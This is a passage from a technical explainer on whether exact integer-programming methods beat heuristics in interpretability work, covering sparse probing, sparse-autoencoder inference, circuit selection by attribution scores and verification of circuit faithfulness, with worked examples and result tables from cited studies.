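The solver minimises a penalised training loss over the candidates it receives, but the table reports the test F1 of a different probe. Hinge loss and F1 can rank neurons differently even on the same data. A positive example with a score of 0.2 adds 0.8 to the hinge loss but counts as a true positive in F1. The solver may therefore select a neuron that separates most examples by a wide margin over one that makes fewer mistakes. Noise in the training data can also lead it to select a neuron that does slightly worse on new examples.

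The result at *k* = 1 must come from differences of this kind. The exact method received only the 50 neurons with the largest mean differences, which always include the one the mean-difference method selects, so the solver could have chosen the same neuron every time.

At *k* = 8 the shortlist matters more. The L1 ranking could use 1,024 neurons, and only about one in 54 billion of their eight-neuron subsets lies entirely within the top 50. The shortlist also scores neurons individually, so it can exclude one that is useful only in combination. Suppose neuron A's activation is a signal plus some noise, and neuron B's is almost entirely the same noise. Subtracting B from A recovers the signal, but B's own mean difference is tiny. If B ranks 300th, the L1 ranking can still give it a large negative weight, but the exact solver cannot select it.

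Many of the solves also ended without a proof of optimality, because Gurnee and colleagues limited each one to 60 seconds. They report that solves often reached this limit, especially for larger *k*. They also often needed a fairly strong L2 penalty, which speeds up the solver but can change the optimal subset.

To test the optimisation itself, a researcher could give every method the same 50 candidates and compare the penalised hinge losses. A solver that ran to completion would find the lowest possible loss. If the heuristic's loss were only slightly higher, the researcher would know that its choice was close to the best possible, which running the heuristic alone cannot establish.

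Gurnee and colleagues wanted proof of optimality for a related reason. When a probe on a few neurons performs badly, the method may have picked the wrong neurons, or no small set may be good enough. Solving the selection problem to proven optimality rules out the first explanation for the given loss and candidate neurons. They suggest using fast heuristics to find promising layers and neurons, then exact methods to improve and verify the selection.

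For larger sets, they introduced a heuristic called adaptive thresholding. It trains a probe on many neurons with a mixed L1 and L2 penalty, keeps those with the largest weights, trains a new probe on them and repeats until one neuron is left. They used this method to study sets of up to 256 neurons, though the table does not include it. Some properties need even more neurons. Accuracy at detecting false factual statements, for example, kept improving until about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90%. An exact search for the best eight neurons would help little with such a property.

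The best predictor on a dataset may not represent the property the researcher has in mind. One neuron reached an F1 above 0.95 at detecting the titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings. The randomly sampled negative examples included few headings, and selecting neurons by exact optimization would not have corrected that.

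A good predictor may also have little effect on the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond to French text. Setting one of these neurons to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% on average in the smallest model, but by only 0.2% in the largest.

### Testing the selected features on images

Baker tested whether features that predict a concept can also be used to add it to an image or remove it. The study used SDXL-Turbo, a text-to-image model, and a sparse autoencoder with 5,120 features for one block of the network. The concepts were 20 kinds of object, such as dogs, towers and flames. For each, Baker generated 25 images and used a segmentation model to label every patch as inside or outside the object.

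Optimal sparse probing and adaptive thresholding both looked for features that separate the two kinds of patch. Optimal sparse probing considered 50 features and selected at most eight, while adaptive thresholding started from 64. Baker's own method, ESSI, compared each feature's share of the total activation on the object with its share on the other 19 objects, and ranked features by how much larger the first share was. All three methods then kept the smallest set of features whose probe reached 95% of the accuracy of a probe that used all the features.

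To remove an object, Baker replaces the activation *z* of each selected feature with

γ × μ × *z*

where μ is the feature's mean activation on the object's images. Setting γ to zero turns the feature off, and a negative γ pushes the activation in the opposite direction. Baker chose γ in two ways. The automatic method takes the weakest edit after which a separate probe still detects the object in at most 5% of the patches where it did before. The search tries seven values from −1 to −30, generates images with each and keeps the value that works best.

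Each removal is tested on 1,000 images, 50 of which should contain the object. The removal score averages the share of those 50 in which a classifier no longer recognises the object and the share of the other 950 in which it still recognises the correct object. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5.

To insert an object, Baker adds the selected features' directions to the region occupied by a different object. The insertion score is the change in the classifier's logit for the new object divided by the average change in the classifier's other 19 logits. The table also includes SAeUron, an earlier method by Cywiński and Deja that chooses features by generating edited images.

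| Method | Removal, automatic γ | Removal, searched γ | Insertion, automatic strength | Insertion, strength from removal search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESSI | 0.833 | 0.911 | 1.994 | 2.641 |
| Adaptive thresholding | 0.830 | 0.845 | 2.481 | 2.520 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.830 | 0.804 | 1.860 | 1.882 |
| SAeUron | 0.850 | 0.960 | 2.592 | 2.476 |

With automatic strengths, the first three methods are nearly tied on removal. With searched strengths, optimal sparse probing falls behind both heuristics, and it has the lowest insertion scores in the table. The heuristics save almost no compute here, since all three methods need about 28 trillion operations per concept. SAeUron needs roughly 9,000 times as many.

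The gap between 0.804 and 0.845 comes from a few objects. Optimal sparse probing and adaptive thresholding have identical searched removal scores on 13 of the 20 objects. Optimal sparse probing scores higher on four of the other seven, including architecture (0.854 against 0.500). It scores much lower on birds, dogs and flames, at about 0.5 each, compared with 0.995, 0.990 and 0.831 for adaptive thresholding. Baker used a single random seed, so another set of objects or images could easily change which method scores higher.

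How the strength is chosen also affects the comparison. Searching for it lowered the exact method's average from 0.830 to 0.804, although it should have helped. For towers, both the exact method and adaptive thresholding fell from 0.950 to 0.550. The search stopped at a strength of 30, while the automatic method could go up to 50, so the search probably settled on edits that were too weak. In the three other blocks that Baker tested, optimal sparse probing matched or beat both heuristics on removal with automatic strengths, but ESSI beat it in all three with searched strengths.

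The many ties are not surprising if one feature clearly stands out for a concept, because an exact solver then has little to improve. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes this situation for features that respond to the first letter of a word. It selected features in two ways, by comparing them with a dense probe's direction and by taking the largest positive weight in an L1-penalised probe. The two methods gave nearly identical results, and most letters had one obvious feature.

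### Prediction and removal need different features

A set of features that is optimal for prediction can be a poor choice for removal. Suppose two features respond to dogs with nearly the same activations. A probe needs only one of them, so a rule that keeps the smallest adequate set will leave out the other. A removal edit may need both, because the omitted feature's contribution would otherwise remain. Gurnee and colleagues note that a search for the sparsest classifier can likewise miss important neurons that are redundant in the dataset, and they recommend removing the selected neurons and searching again.

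The methods also used different training examples. Optimal sparse probing compared patches of a dog with patches of the background, and a feature for animals in general could separate a dog from a lawn well. ESSI ranked features by comparing dogs with the other 19 objects, which favours features specific to dogs. ESSI's advantage over the exact method may therefore come more from this comparison than from its search method. Adaptive thresholding is a closer control because it used the same patches and initial ranking as the exact method, but it had a different loss and could keep up to 64 features.

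SAeUron had the highest removal scores, above those of the exact search, which optimised a predictive surrogate. SAeUron optimised removal directly, using a rough search. It tried eight set sizes with seven strengths each, generated 980 images for every combination and kept the best combination. Those images covered the same 50 artistic styles as the final test, which may have helped.

Baker's results include no optimality gaps, so we don't know which of the probe's selections the solver proved optimal. But a proof for every concept would not have changed the removal scores, because each proof would cover only the penalised hinge loss on labelled patches. An optimality proof for removal would need a bound on the effect on the generated images, and the image model is not convex. Enumeration is possible only for very small sets. Testing all 1,225 pairs from 50 candidates, with 980 images per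 pair at a single strength, would take about 1.2 million images for one concept.

### Choosing features for a single activation

Baker's study took the sparse autoencoder's activations as given. But the autoencoder itself has to solve a selection problem every time it runs, because it must decide which few features in its dictionary make up the current activation. If *y* is the activation and the columns of *D* are the directions of the dictionary's features, the task is to

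minimise ‖*y* − *Ds*‖² over all *s* with at most *k* nonzero entries

The list *s*, called a sparse code, records how much of each feature is present. Finding it is again best-subset selection, with the activation as the target and the features as the candidates. A probe requires one selection per property, whereas sparse coding requires a new one for every token the model processes.

A sparse autoencoder avoids this search. Its encoder multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix, adds a constant to each entry and applies a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Researchers call this amortised inference, because training the encoder once replaces a separate optimisation for every input. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's codes and the best codes an unrestricted search could find.

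A dictionary of three features in two dimensions illustrates the problem. Let their directions be

*d*₁ = (1, 0), *d*₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), *d*₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

which point 120 degrees apart. Suppose at most two features are present at once, in positive amounts, and the activation is 2*d*₁ + *d*₂. Trying each pair of features finds the correct code, (2, 1, 0), and no other pair fits with positive amounts.

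Suppose the encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction. The results are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so ReLU gives the code (1.5, 0, 0). The encoder misses the second feature because the first feature's contribution cancels it.

Different encoder weights would not solve the problem. To measure the amount of feature 1 correctly in every combination, the encoder must respond with 1 to *d*₁ and 0 to *d*₂ and *d*₃. But *d*₁ equals −(*d*₂ + *d*₃), so any linear response that is 0 for *d*₂ and *d*₃ is also 0 for *d*₁.

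O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that when there are more features than dimensions and two or more features can be active together, no encoder with one linear step followed by a simple nonlinearity can recover every sparse code. This holds even when compressed sensing, the mathematical theory of recovering sparse signals, guarantees that a better method could. The theorem covers all possible codes, so an encoder may still do well on the feature combinations most common in its training data.

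### How much better inference helps

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data, where they knew the true codes. Each activation had 8 dimensions and combined 3 of 16 features. They matched each method's learned features to the true ones and scored the method by the average correlation between matched features.

When all the methods had the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the ordinary sparse autoencoder, and optimising the code separately for each input scored highest. Sparse coding alternates between optimising each code and learning the dictionary. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, it recovered the codes more than 10% better than the others. The gap was wider in a larger test with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

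The team also trained three systems on activations from GPT-2 Small, each with a dictionary of 16,896 features. They asked another language model to explain 500 features from each system, then use the explanations to predict which new examples would activate those features. The median F1 of these predictions was about 0.6 for the ordinary autoencoder and 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer. Sparse coding also scored about 0.6, even though it optimises every code. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that they had not tuned it well, but the result is still a reason not to assume that better codes always produce more interpretable features.

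Later work suggests that the dictionary is often the larger problem. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) tested sparse autoencoders on new combinations of familiar features. In a simple version, the training data contain features 1 and 2 together, and 2 and 3 together, but the test data combine 1 and 3. The autoencoders did poorly. FISTA, an iterative algorithm for lasso problems, recovered the features almost perfectly when it had the true dictionary. It did not reach that accuracy with the autoencoder's dictionary, because many of the learned directions were wrong.

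An exact solver would face the same limitation, because even the best code in a bad dictionary would use features that don't match the true ones. However, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that combining per-input optimisation with a dictionary learned for that purpose helped on real activations. In probing tests, this combination beat one common type of sparse autoencoder on all eight datasets for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google.

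Other researchers have replaced the encoder with matching pursuit, a greedy algorithm that predates sparse autoencoders. It picks the feature that best matches the activation, subtracts that feature's contribution and repeats with what is left. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) sets an explicit limit on the number of features and uses matching pursuit to solve the resulting problem approximately, with stored activations as the dictionary. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds the same steps into the autoencoder, so each choice depends on what earlier choices left unexplained.

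*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) gives two guarantees for this approach. The remaining error falls with each step, and the reconstruction approaches the best one the dictionary allows as the number of steps grows. Neither guarantee implies that the first *k* features are the best *k*. The three-neuron example from the discussion of solvers is a counterexample if we treat *y* as the activation and the neurons as dictionary directions. Matching pursuit takes *x*₃ first, so it misses the pair that reconstructs *y* perfectly.

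*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares an encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, a version of matching pursuit that recalculates the amounts of the selected features. In one setting, the features selected by the two methods overlapped by about 82%. Matching pursuit reduced the relative reconstruction error by 0.024, which the paper attributes to the recalculated amounts, not to a better choice of features. It processed activations 2.6 times more slowly than the encoder, and about 11,000 times more slowly with an ordinary dense dictionary.

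Reconstruction error is only a proxy for how meaningful the features are. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, point out that at a fixed sparsity, the dictionary with the lowest error may mix unrelated concepts in one feature. They trained autoencoders for image models to use similar features for neighbouring patches. This improved the recovery of known concepts in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. On a real image model, the features matched concepts better, but reconstruction was somewhat worse.

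### Has anyone solved it exactly?

No study appears to have selected dictionary features for a language model's activations and proved the selection optimal. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes that the exact problem is equivalent to an integer program, but says that solving it to guaranteed optimality would probably be intractable because its dictionaries often have hundreds of thousands of features. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) leaves open which sparse-coding algorithms could handle tens of millions of features, even without a proof of optimality.

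A solver is unnecessary when an activation is a combination of a few features and the dictionary's directions are different enough from one another. Compressed sensing then guarantees that an L1 method will find the right code, which is why FISTA could do so well with the true dictionary on synthetic data. For a trained dictionary, however, it is usually intractable to check a condition such as whether every small set of directions is linearly independent, and real activations never fit the dictionary perfectly.

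Exact methods exist for smaller problems outside interpretability. *Une véritable approche ℓ0 pour l'apprentissage de dictionnaire* (2017), on learning dictionaries with a true limit on the number of features, cites earlier work that solves sparse approximation by mixed-integer programming. Interpretability researchers could try this on a sample of activations, with a shortlist of features for each. At 60 seconds each, the limit used for optimal sparse probing, one machine could process 1,000 activations in about 17 hours, but a million would take nearly two years. Each completed solve would show whether the encoder or matching pursuit had missed a better set of features within the shortlist.

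## Does choosing a circuit by integer programming beat choosing it greedily?

An integer program can find the circuit with the highest total attribution score, a proxy for faithfulness. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues tested this in October 2025 in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, their entry to a competition on finding circuits in language models. Their solver found circuits with much higher total scores than greedy selection did, but these circuits were hardly more faithful.

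### Scoring the edges

Many circuit-finding methods score every edge and then use the scores to select a connected set. Nikankin and colleagues worked on the selection step and took their scores from the method in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024).

That method builds on edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effects of patching from gradients. For an edge from component *u* to component *v*,

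score = (*z*′ − *z*) · (gradient of the loss with respect to *v*'s input)

where *z* is *u*'s output on the clean prompt and *z*′ is its output on the corrupted one. The loss is the task metric with its sign reversed. A positive score therefore means that patching the edge should make the model worse at the task, and a negative score means that patching should make it better.

A gradient describes the loss only near the point where it is measured. Suppose the loss is max(0, 1 − *z*), with *z* = 2 on the clean prompt and *z*′ = 0 on the corrupted one. Patching the edge raises the loss from 0 to 1, but the gradient at *z* = 2 is zero, so EAP scores the edge 0.

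Hanna and colleagues fixed this with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between the two prompts. At the five points 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, the gradients are −1, −1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is −0.4, so the score is (0 − 2) × (−0.4) = 0.8, close to the true effect of 1. In a real model, the method, called EAP-IG, runs the model on several blends of the two prompts' input embeddings. Five blends were enough for GPT-2 Small, where EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on six tasks.

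### Working backward from the output

Simply keeping the highest-scoring edges can leave some that lead nowhere. If no selected edge enters a component, that component receives only corrupted activations, so keeping its output has no effect. Hanna and colleagues avoid many such dead ends by building the circuit backward:

1. Start with the output node alone.
2. List the unused edges that lead into a node already in the circuit.
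3. Add the listed edge with the largest score, ignoring its sign, along with the node it comes from.
4. Repeat until the circuit has the required number of edges, then prune any part with no connection to the input.

A small graph shows how this can go wrong. It has two components, A and B, and the circuit may contain two edges.

| Edge | Score |
|---|---|
| input → A | 3 |
| A → output | 4 |
| input → B | 9 |
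| B → output | 1 |

The two highest-scoring edges are input → B (9) and A → output (4). They total 13 but do not meet, so pruning removes both. Greedy selection first takes A → output, then chooses input → A (3) over B → output (1), for a total of 7. The path through B scores 10, but greedy selection cannot take input → B until it has taken B → output.

Allowing a third edge does not help. Greedy selection would choose B → output, and pruning would then remove it because nothing enters B.

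### The integer program

Besides the 0-or-1 variable *x*ₑ for each edge *e*, the program of Nikankin and colleagues has a variable *y*ᵥ for each node *v*, which is 1 if the circuit uses the node. With *a*ₑ as the edge's score, the solver must

maximise Σₑ *a*ₑ*x*ₑ

subject to these constraints:

| Constraint | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Edge budget | Σₑ *x*ₑ ≤ *k* | The circuit has at most *k* edges |
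| Source and target | *y* = 1 for the input and output nodes | The circuit includes both ends of the model |
| Node-edge consistency | *x*ₑ ≤ *y*ᵤ and *x*ₑ ≤ *y*ᵥ for an edge from *u* to *v* | An edge brings both its nodes with it |
| Outgoing connection | Σ *x*ₑ over edges leaving *u* ≥ *y*ᵤ, except at the output | Every used node sends its result somewhere |
| Incoming connection | Σ *x*ₑ over edges entering *v* ≥ *y*ᵥ, except at the input | Every used node receives something |
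| Positive-edge ratio (optional) | Number of selected edges with *a*ₑ > 0 is at least *r* × *k* | A minimum share of the edges should help the task |

The two connection rules apply to one node at a time, but together they connect the whole circuit. A transformer's graph has no loops, so following selected edges backward from a node eventually leads to the input, and following them forward leads to the output. In the small graph, the pair that totals 13 breaks the rules because no selected edge leaves B, so the solver returns the path through B, which totals 10.

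The researcher chooses *k* in advance, so an optimal solution does not show whether a smaller circuit would be faithful.

Components that hurt the task are part of how the model behaves, so ranking by absolute score keeps them when the goal is to reproduce that behaviour. Nikankin and colleagues found that this ranking can keep too many of them, which the positive-edge ratio is meant to correct. Their greedy version of the ratio rule takes the *r* × *k* edges with the highest positive scores, then fills the remaining places by absolute score.

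The signs of some edges' scores are also unreliable. In a task about completing sentences with the right name, 9.1% of GPT-2 Small's edge scores changed sign across ten samples of the data. For Qwen-2.5 0.5B on multiple-choice questions, the figure was 6.5%. Both figures leave out edges with negligible average scores.

Nikankin and colleagues therefore added a filter based on bootstrapping, which means drawing new datasets at random from the original, with repeats. They scored each edge on ten such datasets and kept it only if the interval

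mean score ± 1.96 × (standard deviation) / √10

lay wholly on one side of a threshold. This filter is more lenient than a normal 95% interval. The standard deviation across bootstrapped datasets already estimates the uncertainty of a score, so dividing it by √10 makes the interval about three times too narrow.

### CMD and CPR

The competition used a benchmark introduced by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It tests a method on circuits of many sizes. If *f*(*k*) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share *k* of the model's edges, the two measures are

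CPR = ∫ *f*(*k*) d*k*

CMD = ∫ |1 − *f*(*k*)| d*k*

with *k* running from 0 to 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is better when higher, and rewards circuits that do the task well. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is better when lower, and rewards circuits that match the full model. A circuit without the components that hurt the task can outperform the model. If its faithfulness is 1.4, it raises CPR, but for CMD it is as far off as a circuit at 0.6.

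Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and estimate the areas from those points. Small circuits contribute very little to these areas. A method that improved faithfulness by 0.2 for every circuit up to 1% of the edges would change either area by only about 0.002. Half of the total area comes from circuits that keep more than half the model's edges.

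*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-1.7B. One ranking of components recovered the behaviour from the smallest circuits onward. A second recovered nothing until the circuit reached about 1% of the candidates, and then overshot the full model. The second ranking still scored slightly better on both measures, with a CPR of 1.01 against 0.94 and a CMD of 0.05 against 0.06.

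Another criticism of CMD, made in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), is that it penalizes methods that correctly identify harmful components. These methods include the components in the circuit because their absolute scores are large, but the components lower the circuit's faithfulness and so worsen its CMD.

### What the solver changed

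Nikankin and colleagues tested three models on up to three tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The multiple-choice task (MCQA) has questions about the colour of an object, and ARC-Easy has school science questions. The CMD scores on the validation data were as follows.

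| Task and model | Greedy | Integer program | Greedy with ratio rule | Greedy with bootstrapping | Integer program with ratio rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 0.041 | 0.037 | 0.022 | 0.097 | 0.037 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.025 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.285 | 0.024 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 2B | 0.056 | 0.065 | 0.061 | 0.035 | 0.059 |
| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.140 | 0.135 | 0.148 | 0.326 | 0.135 |
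| MCQA, Gemma-2 2B | 0.123 | 0.125 | 0.106 | 0.091 | 0.105 |
| ARC-Easy, Gemma-2 2B | 0.042 | 0.048 | 0.055 | 0.049 | 0.048 |

The integer program alone beat greedy selection in three of the six settings. Its CMD ranged from 10% lower than the greedy method's to about 15% higher, and all three losses were on Gemma-2, the largest model. On IOI with GPT-2, the ratio rule cut the greedy method's CMD almost in half without a solver. That result may overstate the rule's value, because the team chose the ratio for each setting on the same validation data.

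The solver did no better on CPR.

| Task and model | Greedy | Integer program | Greedy with bootstrapping | Integer program with bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 2.930 | 2.915 | 3.187 | 3.177 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 2.255 | 2.193 | 2.620 | 2.589 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 2B | 5.441 | 5.349 | 5.609 | 5.441 |
| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 1.242 | 1.384 | 1.255 | 1.351 |
| MCQA, Gemma-2 2B | 1.822 | 1.824 | 1.914 | 1.926 |
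| ARC-Easy, Gemma-2 2B | 1.922 | 1.920 | 1.985 | 2.010 |

Without bootstrapping, the integer program beat greedy selection in two of the six settings, one of them by 0.002. Bootstrapping raised the greedy method's CPR in all six. After bootstrapping, replacing greedy selection with the integer program helped in three settings and hurt in three. But bootstrapping made CMD worse in four settings, and on IOI with Qwen-2.5 it raised CMD more than tenfold.

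The results for the ratio rule are hard to reconcile with the published constraint. In the integer program, minimum ratios from 0.6 to 0.9 gave exactly the same CMD as no minimum, while ratios from 0.3 to 0.55 changed it in five settings. If the best circuit satisfies a minimum of 0.9, it also satisfies a minimum of 0.3, so the looser minimum should not have changed the CMD. Either the code differed from the formula or some runs stopped before reaching the optimum. The paper reports no optimality gaps that would settle this.

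For the final tests, the team paired the integer program with the ratio rule for CMD and with bootstrapping for CPR. Each combination beat greedy selection in four of six settings. The largest gain was on IOI with Qwen-2.5, where CPR rose from 2.27 to 2.51. The test results do not include the integer program alone or bootstrapping alone, but on that setting's validation data, bootstrapping raised CPR and the integer program lowered it.

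The organisers also used private test data to score an entry that combined all three techniques (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). The entry had a higher CPR than the benchmark's own EAP-IG circuits in seven of nine settings. Its CMD was better in three settings, equal in three and worse in three, including MCQA with Llama-3.1 8B, where it scored 0.45 against 0.14. Arad and colleagues suggest that the gains came from removing inconsistent edges and from mixing positive edges with high-magnitude ones, and do not credit the solver.

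A competing team, Mondorf and colleagues, averaged the edge scores from four methods instead of changing how edges were selected. Their entry had a higher CPR than the integer-programming entry in all three settings they entered, for example 2.43 against 1.89 on IOI with GPT-2. The CMD results were mixed.

### Why a higher total did not help

In early experiments, Nikankin and colleagues found that the solver was far better than greedy selection at maximising the total attribution score, but this did not significantly improve faithfulness. They conclude that attribution scores still do not accurately reflect the true importance of edges, and that integer programming might help more with better scores.

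Better estimates of each edge's own effect may not be enough to produce a better circuit. Mueller and colleagues tested circuits built from exact patching, which measures each edge's effect instead of estimating it from gradients. On IOI with GPT-2, exact scores gave a CMD of 0.02, against 0.03 for EAP-IG. With Qwen-2.5, exact scores gave 0.49, against 0.02 for EAP-IG. Exact patching was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, which may explain part of the difference. But Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's edge rankings were less similar to those from exact patching than plain EAP's were, even though EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's.

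Adding up separate effects also goes wrong when one component backs up another. Suppose component A contributes 4 points to a model's logit difference, and component B contributes 3.5 points, but only if A is missing. Components C and D always contribute 0.6 each. The full model scores 5.2, and the model with everything patched scores 0.

| Component | Effect of patching it alone |
|---|---|
| A | 0.5 |
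| B | 0 |
| C | 0.6 |
| D | 0.6 |

A solver limited to two components will choose C and D, with a total of 1.2, and can prove that no other pair has a higher total. But the circuit {C, D} produces only 1.2 of the model's 5.2 points, a faithfulness of 0.23. {A, C} has a lower total, 1.1, but produces 4.6 points, a faithfulness of 0.88.

The additive score fails because a circuit test patches A and B together. Patching both costs 4 points, while their separate effects add up to 0.5. The missing 3.5 points are the interaction between them. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove a general version:

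effect of patching a set = sum of the single effects + an interaction term for every subset of two or more components

In GPT-2 Small, the heads of a well-known circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) interact strongly with the heads outside it. Patching the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and patching the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Patching all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, about 2.5 less than the sum. The heads outside the circuit help the model when the circuit is intact but push it toward the wrong name when the circuit is patched.

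The IOI circuit also contains real backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) removed the three heads that normally copy the correct name to the output. The logit difference changed by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads took over. Removing the primary and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as their individual effects would suggest.

EAP-IG barely detected the backup heads. Its scores ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Gong and colleagues raised this to 94% by measuring how much each head's effect grew after the three primary heads were removed. This requires knowing the primary heads in advance. They also prove that no score based on one component at a time in the intact model can always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

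### Adding interactions to the search

An integer program can include interactions between pairs. If *a*ᵢ is the effect of patching component *i* alone and *q*ᵢⱼ is the interaction between *i* and *j*, the solver would

minimise Σᵢ *a*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ *q*ᵢⱼ(1 − *x*ᵢ)(1 − *x*ⱼ)

which is the estimated damage from patching everything outside the circuit. In the backup example, the only nonzero interaction is 3.5, between A and B. The estimated damage is then 4 for {C, D} and 0.6 for {A, C}, both correct, and the solver would choose {A, C} or the equally good {A, D}.

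Measuring the interactions takes a lot of compute. GPT-2 Small has 10,296 pairs of heads but about 528 million pairs of edges, and interactions among three or more components can matter too. Nikankin and colleagues report that even the additive program scales poorly with the number of edges, which limited the models and tasks they could test, and that it improves faithfulness only modestly. No study from 2026 appears to have put interaction terms into an integer program for circuits, though several have used them in heuristics.

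Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, show that gradients could make pairs cheaper to estimate. When two edges enter the same component and patching changes their signals only slightly, the interaction is approximately

Δ₁ᵀ*Q*Δ₂

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the two signals and *Q* is the matrix of second derivatives of the task metric. They did not use this formula to select circuits. Instead they trained a graph neural network, which passes information between connected edges, to predict which edges belong to a circuit. On 16 small transformers with known circuits, a typical circuit edge outranked a non-circuit edge 94.6% of the time. Without connections between the edges, the figure fell to 92.6%, so most of the accuracy did not depend on them.

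Scoring whole sets avoids measuring each interaction separately. *Slaying the Hydra* repeatedly draws sets of attention heads, patches each set and learns which heads to draw more often. It starts with large sets, where a primary head and its backup are likely to appear together, then moves to smaller ones. Across 15 combinations of model and task, this gave better predicted results than training on single heads. But with one fixed configuration per model, average faithfulness was 0.59, the same as for exact patching of one head at a time. These averages give more weight to small circuits than CPR and CMD do.

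A circuit search can also optimise measured faithfulness directly. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) trained a reinforcement-learning agent to remove edges from GPT-2 Small, rewarding it for small circuits and penalising it if faithfulness fell below a target. The agent still depended on additive scores, because it could keep only edges from the 3,000 that EAP-IG ranked highest. It found faithful circuits for behaviours it had not trained on, but these were larger and took more computation to find than circuits from a separate search for each behaviour.

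None of these methods proves that its circuit is the best. With few enough components, a researcher can measure every interaction instead of relying on a surrogate. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) did this for ten heads in GPT-2 Small, running all 1,024 combinations on IOI in about 21 minutes on one processor. One head had a score of −0.05 when patched alone but a pair-level contribution of 0.59. An additive program that maximised signed scores would have left that head out unless the circuit needed it to connect other components.

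## How can a circuit be proved faithful, and proved the smallest?

Testing all 1,024 combinations of ten heads shows which combination works best on the prompts used, but another prompt could give a different result. In February 2026, Hadad and colleagues published methods for certifying that a circuit is faithful throughout a region of inputs and for bounding the size of the smallest such circuit. They tested these methods on small image networks because verification software is still too limited for state-of-the-art models.

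### Faithfulness over a region

The study used four networks. One recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and has 34 neurons, in layers of 13, 11 and 10 (the paper also gives the total as 31). The other three are convolutional networks, whose components here are filters that each scan the image for one pattern. The CIFAR-10 network classifies small photographs with 72 filters, the GTSRB network classifies traffic signs with 48, and TaxiNet uses 8 to predict a control value for a taxiing aircraft from images of a runway.

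A circuit is input-robust if its output stays within a tolerance δ of the model's for every input in a region. In the experiments, each region contains an image and every version of it in which no pixel changes by more than a set amount, the radius. The experiments compare the logit for the correct class, or TaxiNet's single output, and set the components outside the circuit to zero.

A model with one input and two neurons shows why a test on a single image can mislead. Suppose its output is

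*f*(*z*) = ReLU(*z*) + 10 × ReLU(*z* − 0.9)

and the circuit keeps only the first neuron. At *z* = 0.5 the second neuron outputs 0, so the circuit matches the model perfectly. It also matches everywhere within 0.3 of that point. But a radius of 0.5 takes in *z* = 1, where the model outputs 2 and the circuit outputs 1. With δ = 0.5, the circuit is robust at the smaller radius and not at the larger one, and running it at *z* = 0.5 cannot reveal the difference.

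### Two networks in one query

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. It tries to prove that the condition holds throughout the region or to find an input that violates it. Input robustness is awkward to state in this form because it compares two networks, the model and the circuit.

Hadad and colleagues solve this with what they call a siamese encoding. They copy the model, fix the non-circuit components of the copy at zero, and feed the same image to both. For MNIST, the joint network has 20 outputs, ten from the model and ten from the circuit. If the image shows a 3, the two outputs for "3" must differ by at most δ.

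*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a new file format in which one query can refer to several networks, so later studies may not have to build the joint network by hand.

### What the verifier does

The steps between ReLUs are linear, so they translate directly into linear constraints. Each ReLU needs a little more. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, write *y* = max(*x*, 0) with one switch *a*, given that *x* lies between known bounds *l* and *u*:

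*y* ≥ 0, *y* ≥ *x*, *y* ≤ *u* × *a*, *y* ≤ *x* − *l*(1 − *a*), *a* ∈ {0, 1}

These constraints force *y* = *x* when *a* = 1 and *y* = 0 when *a* = 0. The bounds *l* and *u* serve the same purpose as *M* in the program for selecting neurons, and tighter bounds again make the problem easier. *SART* (2026) gives a version with a single *M*, the larger of |*l*| and |*u*|, which is valid but looser when the two differ.

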